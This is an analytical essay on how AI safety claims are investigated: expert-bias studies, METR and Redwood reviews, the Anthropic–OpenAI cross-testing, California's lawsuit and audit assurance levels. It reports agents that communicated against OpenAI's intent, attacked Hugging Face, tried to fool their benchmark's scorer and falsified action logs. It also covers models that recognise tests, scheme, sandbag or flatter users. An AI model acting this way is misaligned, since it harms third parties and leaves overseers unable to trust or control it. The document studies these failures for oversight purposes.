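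Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the decisive fact never came out, referees decided more accurately under the inquisitorial procedure than under the adversarial one. Shin's theory predicts the opposite, because a judge in an adversarial procedure can learn from the silence of a party who should have had proof. Referees who had listened to opposing parties were more inclined to split the stake equally, which gives half of it to the wrong party when the other deserves it all.

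Shin's reasoning about what an ideal judge could learn could still be right, but this suggests that real people don't reliably learn it, and that they compromise when neither side has proved its case. An AI regulator might do the same by approving a model with a few token restrictions. If the regulator wants developers to bear the burden of proof, it should say in advance that an unproven claim fails, rather than rely on its officials to draw the right conclusion from silence.

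The evidence on honesty is more favorable to opposing parties. In Boudreau and McCubbins's (2008) experiments, reported in *Nothing But the Truth?*, jurors listened to competing experts. Contrary to the predictions of game theory, competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough for the jurors to make better decisions. But this result only concerns whether experts choose to lie, and experts can also be biased without knowing it.

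### Experts who knew which side had hired them

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists and led them to believe they were advising on a real legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers first gave them free training in two standard tools, the PCL-R, which measures psychopathy, and the Static-99, which estimates how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Three weeks later the experts returned to score offenders whom a state was supposedly considering for long-term confinement, at $100 per file. Before they began, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

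All the experts scored the same three files from real cases. On the PCL-R, those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. A score of 30 usually marks an offender as dangerous, so a three-point difference could put an offender above or below that threshold depending on who had hired the expert.

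The researchers also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, as a court might hear them. In 29% of pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R, a gap that ordinary measurement error should produce less than 3% of the time. The Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement, showed the same bias to a lesser extent.

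Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences. Only four of the 108 experts guessed the case was a pretence. When the researchers later sent them their scores, the experts tended to think others were the vulnerable ones. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An AI evaluator's sincere belief in its own neutrality is therefore weak evidence that it is neutral.

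The experiment had no experts working for a neutral client, so it can't show whether opposing experts' biases cancel out when a court hears both, as the theories about opposing parties suggest. If one side's experts moved further from the right score than the other's, the average would still be wrong. A commissioned AI evaluation usually has no second expert, so even this rough correction isn't available.

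The result is also striking because the incentive was so weak. The Gujarat auditors skewed their readings in favor of factories that could hire them again, whereas these experts shifted their scores for a stranger who paid a flat fee and had talked to them for 15 minutes. Paying AI assessors a fixed amount, or nothing, may therefore fail to remove the bias if they still feel that they are on the developer's team. Assessors who spend months in a developer's offices will also hear its point of view for much longer than these experts heard their client's.

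### Attempts to repeat and reduce the bias

Later research has given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, cite studies of actual Canadian cases that found similar gaps in PCL-R scores between experts for the prosecution, the court and the defence. In experiments, Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias by giving mock experts letters from opposing sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues used the same materials and could not reproduce it.

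Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, who judged whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. The case was deliberately ambiguous. Participants received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, from a lawyer for the alleged victim or from the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the defence rated the allegation at about 20 on average and those working for the alleged victim's lawyer at about 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

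The bias did appear in the evidence that participants considered most important. The researchers scored each participant's choices from −1, if all supported the defence, to +1, if all supported the alleged victim. The defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than those of the victim's lawyer, a barely statistically significant difference. Participants working for the court scored in between and did not differ significantly from either side.

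The weaker result doesn't overturn Murrie and colleagues' finding. More than half of the German participants were still studying, and the sample was smaller than the researchers had planned because many volunteers lacked the necessary knowledge. German experts must also rule out other explanations before they call an allegation credible, and nearly all participants focused on reasons to doubt it. Such a strict standard may limit how much a client's wishes affect the conclusion, though this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

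Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Sauerland and colleagues also had no success when they asked people to consider evidence on both sides or gave them alternative scenarios. A checklist is therefore unlikely to do much to correct for a client's influence on AI assessors.

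Bias can come from experts' choice of clients as well as from the side that hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked where the death penalty was legal. About two thirds would take death penalty cases for the defence, the prosecution and the court, and 20% would take none. The 9% who would work for the defence but not the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for all three. Nobody would work only for the prosecution, or only for the prosecution and the court.

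AI evaluators may sort themselves in a similar way. If the people most worried about a company refuse to work with it, the remaining candidates will be more sympathetic to it than the field as a whole, even if the company never screens for opinions. Choosing assessors at random from those candidates would not correct this.

Public employment doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study of 109 evaluators of sex offenders. Those employed by state agencies reported risk more like prosecution experts than defence experts. Their employer may have influenced them, but the study looked at existing habits, so it can't rule out that people with those views were more likely to take the job.

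### From mock trials to AI assessment

The 1973 experiment is hard to apply to AI, because law students spending points in a laboratory have little in common with a team of specialists who spend weeks on a model. The experiment with forensic experts is easier to apply, because they had done this kind of work for a living and believed that the case was real. AI assessors usually work in teams, where a colleague may notice that someone is being too generous, but the whole team normally has the same client.

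A bigger difference is that AI evaluators have to invent their tests. The law students always got a fact when they paid for one, and both sides bought from the same supply at the same prices. An AI team may spend a week on an attack that fails, so its willingness to keep trying could matter more than the students' did. Opposing parties might have a larger advantage than the 1973 results suggest, or a smaller one if the critic lacks the developer's access and computing power.

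The forensic results apply best to tasks in which experts score existing material. When Anthropic's specialists scored the help they got from Mythos 5.1, they made judgements much like those on the PCL-R. An automated test that counts correct answers leaves less room for such bias once someone has chosen the questions and settings. Otzipka and Volbert also cite research by McAuliff and Arter, which found that experts' loyalty to their side showed most when the evidence was ambiguous, as evidence about AI safety very often is.

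Blind scoring would be a cheap remedy. An intermediary could remove the developer's name from transcripts, mix in transcripts from other models, and send them to graders who don't know who is paying or which answer the client wants. This would probably work better than asking graders to be careful. People who design the tests or need access to the developer's systems can't be blinded, because they have to know whose model it is, but they could at least get a neutral briefing. The lawyer in the American experiment gave each group a pep talk, and the German letters presented one side's case unless they came from the court, so one-sided briefings may have caused some of the bias that looks like loyalty to a client.

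An experiment on AI claims themselves would be feasible. A government institute could plant known flaws in copies of a safeguard and recruit experienced testers, who would all get the same access, hours and flat fee. It would randomly assign each tester to be told that they were working for the developer, a critic or a neutral panel. The institute could then count how many planted flaws each group reported, and how many of the other problems they reported were real. To compare the full procedures, it would also have to give the reports to judges who didn't know where the flaws were and see which judges got closest to the truth.

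## How AI safety claims have been investigated

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how these procedures work for AI comes from past inquiries. Developers agreed to take part in the first four below, but OpenAI is a defendant in the fifth.

| Inquiry | Who started it | Who set the questions | What the investigators could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models (August 2025) | The two companies | Each tester | Public models, with some safety filters relaxed |
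| METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report (October 2025) | Anthropic | Anthropic, then METR | The unredacted report, internal evidence, one interviewed employee |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR, by agreement with four developers | METR and the developers negotiated the terms | Internal models and some non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack (August 2026) | OpenAI and METR | Mostly METR, within dates that OpenAI set | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers |
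| California sues OpenAI (November 2026) | The state | The state | Whatever OpenAI hands over or a judge orders it to produce |

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR's review of Anthropic comes closest to the work of an inquisitorial judge. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting on their own. It asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and on its planned redactions. METR replied with a checklist of the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one.

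One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers search this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

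METR got this correction by asking twice, without attacking the model or accusing anyone of lying. But Anthropic did the second search itself, so METR depended on the company to report an answer that weakened the company's own case. METR tried to reduce that dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

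METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue unwanted goals by something like instinct, without writing about them, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR also thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out that the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. METR still judged the risk low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

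METR and Anthropic exchanged several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the final version lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between, which is a good reason to hold such a review before publication. But the final documents make Anthropic's original analysis look better than it was, although METR gives the earlier counts in a footnote.

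Anthropic's public report left out details of how it trains models, filters their training data and estimates the differences between generations. METR had both the public version and a fuller one, so it could check the redactions, which readers of the public version could not. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, and it considered them reasonable.

### Rivals as testers

The exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI was closer to the opposed procedure, because each company let a competitor decide how to examine its models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic picked four OpenAI models and ran some of its strongest in-house tests on them in June and early July. An agent built on Claude produced thousands of simulated conversations. Claude also scored the results,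 usually with the tested model's identity hidden, but its scores might still have favored answers that resembled its own.

OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to go along with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them too much. In the worst cases, which were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

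A hostile tester, like the advocates in the 1973 experiment, would probably not have published that last finding or the praise for o3. Anthropic and OpenAI each knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be gentle. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

Anthropic's summary describes OpenAI's o4-mini more favorably than its detailed results do. The summary rates o3 and o4-mini as good as Anthropic's models or better overall, but the account of the simulated conversations puts o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures. Both can be true because the overall rating also covers other tests.

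Anthropic used OpenAI's API for outside developers and couldn't read the models' private reasoning. The exercise therefore can't show whether OpenAI already knew about the problems in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and had left them out of its publications. Both companies had released the models before the tests began, so a bad result could embarrass a company but not delay a release. Each company gave its rival a second set of expensive tests, designed by people with different ideas about what might go wrong. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can think of every useful test.

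### One report on four companies

METR examined several developers at once for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to cause meaningful damage for now.

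The developers could hardly have given this account themselves, because their system cards cover released models and METR looked at models in internal use. Each company also knows far more about its own safeguards than about its rivals', so only an outsider with access to all four could say that they shared the problem.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, reports that METR also prepared a private report for each company. METR's main public conclusion concerns the companies as a group. Publishing findings without saying which company they apply to, known as non-attribution, makes it easier for competitors to take part because none of them has to fear coming last in a public ranking. But it also protects the worst performer and casts suspicion on the others. If an assessor announces that one of four companies has a serious gap in its monitoring, a customer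 who knows nothing else has to assume a 25% chance that any given company is the one with the gap.

Milgrom and Roberts's argument about silence may offer a partial remedy. If the agreements allowed it, a company with a good report could publish it in full. Customers would then begin to wonder why the other companies hadn't, since everyone knows that each of them has a private report.

### Six days at OpenAI

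On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood jointly published another. The joint investigation began with an agreement on 29 July to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already published for inquiries of this kind, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their misbehaviour. If it had, some of the blame would shift from the models to the benchmark, but the question was fair because METR found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were mistakenly impossible.

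OpenAI set the date range as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The parties agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI was conducting its own investigation, and what it planned to change. They also left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They wrote in their early reports that this material was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and, on the last visit, supplied more transcripts from a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have missed more than three quarters of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying them, but it could have declined.

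The larger set of transcripts let METR and Redwood describe events too large to see in any single transcript. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, which all looked like tests of a technique.

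The investigators couldn't read all of this, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models whose agents had worked together without permission during the incident. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. The investigators were independent of OpenAI but relied on its model to read much of the evidence, so a rival's model or more human readers would have been a useful check.

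The team also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry into causes would need, including the ability to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier signs of it. METR and Redwood therefore established much of what the agents did but not how training had led them to do it.

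METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope, so the joint report can't show which parts of OpenAI's account were wrong or incomplete. The two reports came out on the same day, and readers may assume that one confirms the other. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

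On the forum LessWrong, a reader of METR's report criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested making such inquiries compulsory after serious incidents. METR and Redwood thought the investigation set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because the public learned a great deal from the investigation but OpenAI decided what to leave out of it.

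### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, is pursuing several of the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from its testing environment. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

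OpenAI and Bonta seem to disagree less about what the agents did than about what it means. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and promised stronger controls. Bonta calls it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. A judge will have to choose between two explanations of largely the same facts, the situation Froeb and colleagues analysed.

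California is suing OpenAI under a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also accuses it of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR used in six days. The state could argue for a much higher count, but orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company.

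The state's count of 80 incidents shows both the value and the danger of an opposed investigation. It is some evidence that the July attack was part of a broader pattern, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask about. But Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The count can't show how serious most of them were.

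OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesman who cited the company's "detailed technical and independent reports" as evidence of its openness. The independent report supports OpenAI's claim to have shared a lot of evidence, but it is not evidence against the state's main allegation, that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, because METR and Redwood didn't assess the safeguards.

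As of late November 2026, no ruling on Bonta's allegations had been reported. He repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What a court can compel, and what it costs

If a company refuses to give an invited assessor a document, the assessor can only complain or leave. A state can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence, and ask a judge to enforce it. For example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear and hand over listed records about the July attack. The order defines "OpenAI" to include its board members, employees and affiliated companies. In a lawsuit, lawyers can also question witnesses under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. A judge who finds against the company can order it to change what it does, whereas METR can only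 make recommendations.

These powers haven't yet produced much evidence in California. The state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Bonta alleges that, by mid-November, OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) summarizes his accusations as stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

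METR and Redwood had received over a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks of their agreement. The contrast is striking even if Bonta's account is one-sided. Most likely, it arose because OpenAI could redact what METR published but can't control what a prosecutor does with a document. A company has good reason to be more open with an investigator who can't punish it. The state might eventually get much more than METR did if a judge orders OpenAI to produce it.

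METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI and about six weeks after the attack. The state took four months just to file suit, and a trial could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved. A lawsuit is therefore too slow for deciding whether a company should release a model next month, and is better suited to establishing whether the company deceived people and what it owes them.

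Compulsion may also make employees less candid. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena, one of which asks for the names of staff who raised safety concerns. Those names would help investigators, since people who gave warnings could show what the company knew. But an engineer who expects to be named in a legal file may avoid putting the next warning in writing. By contrast, METR found the nine OpenAI researchers it spoke to forthcoming, even though they knew their employer had arranged the conversations.

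Courts don't guarantee publicity either. A judge can keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone rules on the facts. The public might then learn less from the lawsuit than it did from METR and Redwood.

### Attackers who work for a neutral body

A neutral body can hire people to attack a company's safeguards and then assess what they find. METR did something like this when it placed a red-teamer, David Rein, inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours, he found several weaknesses that models could exploit, but also that the models were still too clumsy to do serious damage with them. An attacker who worked for a campaign group or earned a bonus for each weakness would have had little reason to report the models' clumsiness, and one who worked for Anthropic might have played down the weaknesses.

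This design gives a determined searcher access that a company would probably never grant to an opponent. It also separates the question of whether a weakness exists from how much it matters, which usually takes more judgement to decide. As with opposing teams inside one assessor, someone other than the attacker should write the conclusion. A hired attacker still needs the developer to grant access.

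### The right to correct errors

Another mixed design, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, would let the developer correct factual errors in an audit but not influence the conclusions. More contact with a company can help outsiders fix their errors. For example, METR and Redwood at first thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name.

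METR gave Anthropic and OpenAI different amounts of influence over its reports. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would look only for confidential information, and it changed nothing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to its further feedback. Those edits go beyond correcting errors. Readers take a serious flaw more seriously when they find it in the opening summary than in an appendix, even if every fact is the same.

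METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but admits that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by its awareness that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. An assessor that depends on future invitations can't easily ignore a company's suggestions about tone, even if its contract allows it to.

One way to enforce the rule would be to send the developer only the factual part of a draft, without the conclusions, and to publish a list of the changes the developer requested. Someone who took no part in the assessment could check the conclusions for secrets. The list would have to describe some requests vaguely to protect those secrets, but readers would still know how many requests the developer made and how many the assessor accepted.

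Even a developer that corrects only genuine errors can make a report less accurate. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that make the developer look worse and five that make it look better. The developer has reason to point out only the first five. If it does, the final report will have half as many errors, but all of them will favour the developer. The obvious safeguard is to also show the factual draft to someone who would benefit from correcting the other five, such as a vetted critic or, after an attack like the one in July, the company that the agents broke into.

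## What checkers may see and what they may publish

A checker that sees a developer's secrets usually has to promise to keep them, so its readers get a conclusion without some of the evidence and must decide whether to trust the checker. Readers don't have to trust a checker nearly as much if it uses only public documents, but those documents may leave out the most important facts.

METR faced this problem in autumn 2026. It spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration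 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say this openly, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to the German text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

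Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and readers can't tell whether safety or business explains a particular redaction.

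The same project showed that private access can reveal how close a judgment was when the public report does not. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

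### Conclusions that depend on secrets

Shlegeris calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to pick another name. His criterion is whether a conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state. If an assessor writes that a company ran a certain test 40 times, readers only have to believe that the assessor isn't lying. If it writes that, based on private facts, the risk looks acceptable, readers also have to trust its judgement, which can be poor even when the assessor is honest.

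The secrets may belong to the company or to the assessor. Shlegeris classifies METR's review of the Anthropic sabotage report as relying on company secrets. He classifies the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK AI Security Institute as relying on assessor secrets, presumably because a developer could train its models on published test questions. METR's report on four companies withheld little, mainly which finding applied to which company.

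The alternative is to use only evidence that the intended reader already has or is cleared to see. Shlegeris's examples include AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, which both rate developers, and Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' written reasoning. The Redwood review shows that this approach can work for technical claims if the developer discloses enough. Readers who distrust the assessor can go through the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. But the developer decides what to disclose, and nobody should publish the details of a model's help with a pathogen.

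The choice also depends on the reader. The public may not be able to see how a conclusion based on secrets was reached, but a regulator who can read the whole file can. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Sharing the full report this way helps the public only if one of those recipients is willing to object.

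Assessors could help readers judge how much they must still take on trust by giving two conclusions, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. A sceptical reader loses little by ignoring the confidential evidence if the two are close. If they are far apart, the case depends on evidence only the assessor has seen, and the reader can ask for a second team to examine it.

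### What each kind of access can reveal

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, sorts access by depth. With *black-box* access, a tester sends the model queries and sees only the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the scores the model gives to possible next words, or its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). *White-box* access covers everything: the model's weights (the numbers set by training), architecture, training data and the documents written during development.

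Queries show how a model behaves in the situations a tester thinks to create. They reveal much less about why the model refused a request, or whether it would still refuse after more training. Examining the model's internals may help explain a refusal, because researchers can look for patterns in the activations that go with deception, for example. The methods of this research, called interpretability, are still young.

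Training records show what the developer rewarded. Anthropic gave a mistaken answer about pressure on its models' chain of thought, a question that training records could help settle but that no number of queries to the models could. Records of how a company uses its models internally can reveal misbehaviour that happened outside any test. But checkers also have to interpret the records, and the people who made them know which ones are unreliable.

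Talking with staff is valuable mostly because assessors learn where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An engineer may mention a test the team dropped, and the assessor can then ask for the files. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR had existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews.

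Deeper access also creates more security risks. Hurel and colleagues list seven, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the assessment ends. Google supported their project, and developers have an interest in stressing these dangers, but spies would still have reason to target an assessor's laptop. Hurel and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

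OpenAI went further in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which a researcher from METR and another from Redwood examined its internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the devices they used never left the building. Precautions like these reduce the risk of theft without hiding anything from the assessor. Refusing to show a document protects it better but leaves a gap in the assessment.

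### Models that recognise tests

Query-only access has become weaker because some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Such a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. This could happen without any intent to deceive, if training taught the model to take extra care in situations that resemble tests.

Models may also deceive deliberately. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with it in controlled tests of several leading models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, meaning it did badly on purpose, to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It was less deceptive overall than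 the earlier o3, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected its behaviour. These tests put 2025 models in artificial situations, so the results show that sandbagging can happen but not how common it is in current products.

A model's score can be misleading if the model recognises when it is being tested. In a hypothetical example, a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognises as tests but misbehaves in 10% of all others, including those in real use. If it recognises 800 of 1,000 test tasks, it misbehaves in 20 of the other 200, and the tester reports a rate of 2%. The developer then trains a new version that recognises 950 of the 1,000 tests but still misbehaves in 10% of tasks in real use. It misbehaves in five of the remaining 50 tests, so the reported rate falls to 0.5% and the model appears four times safer.

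A tester who sees only the answers can't tell this apart from real progress. A tester with more access can check in several ways. One is to read transcripts of ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test for the model to recognise. The model's raw chain of thought may mention a suspicion that the task is artificial, and its activations may show signs of a suspicion it doesn't write down. A tester can also examine checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see when the good behaviour appeared and what else changed then. None of these is conclusive. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which makes its written reasoning a less reliable guide.

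Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons why testing the finished model just before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

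### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader who sees the word "audited" needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose showing this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which they define by how far the auditor relies on the company and how much of the company it examines.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for leading AI systems in general. An AAL-1 audit can reveal that a safeguard fails, but it gives little protection against a company that supplies a misleading record.

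At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They also look at risks across the whole company, including those from its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. An auditor at AAL-2 might notice that a company's account of a test doesn't match its internal files, but a determined company could still mislead the auditor.

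At AAL-3, auditors would assume still less and examine more of the company's systems and processes. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, which is very demanding because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing from the files. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and early pilots.

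Suppose a company claims that it tested the same model it released. At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the company's record of which version it tested. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare that record with other files and ask the engineers. At AAL-3, the auditor might trace the model through the company's systems directly, and at AAL-4 would also have to rule out that somebody had forged the evidence.

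Even findings with a high level of assurance can become outdated, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. In their pilot at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

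### Anthropic's three tiers

An auditor's contract determines what the auditor can see and say. In the week of Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

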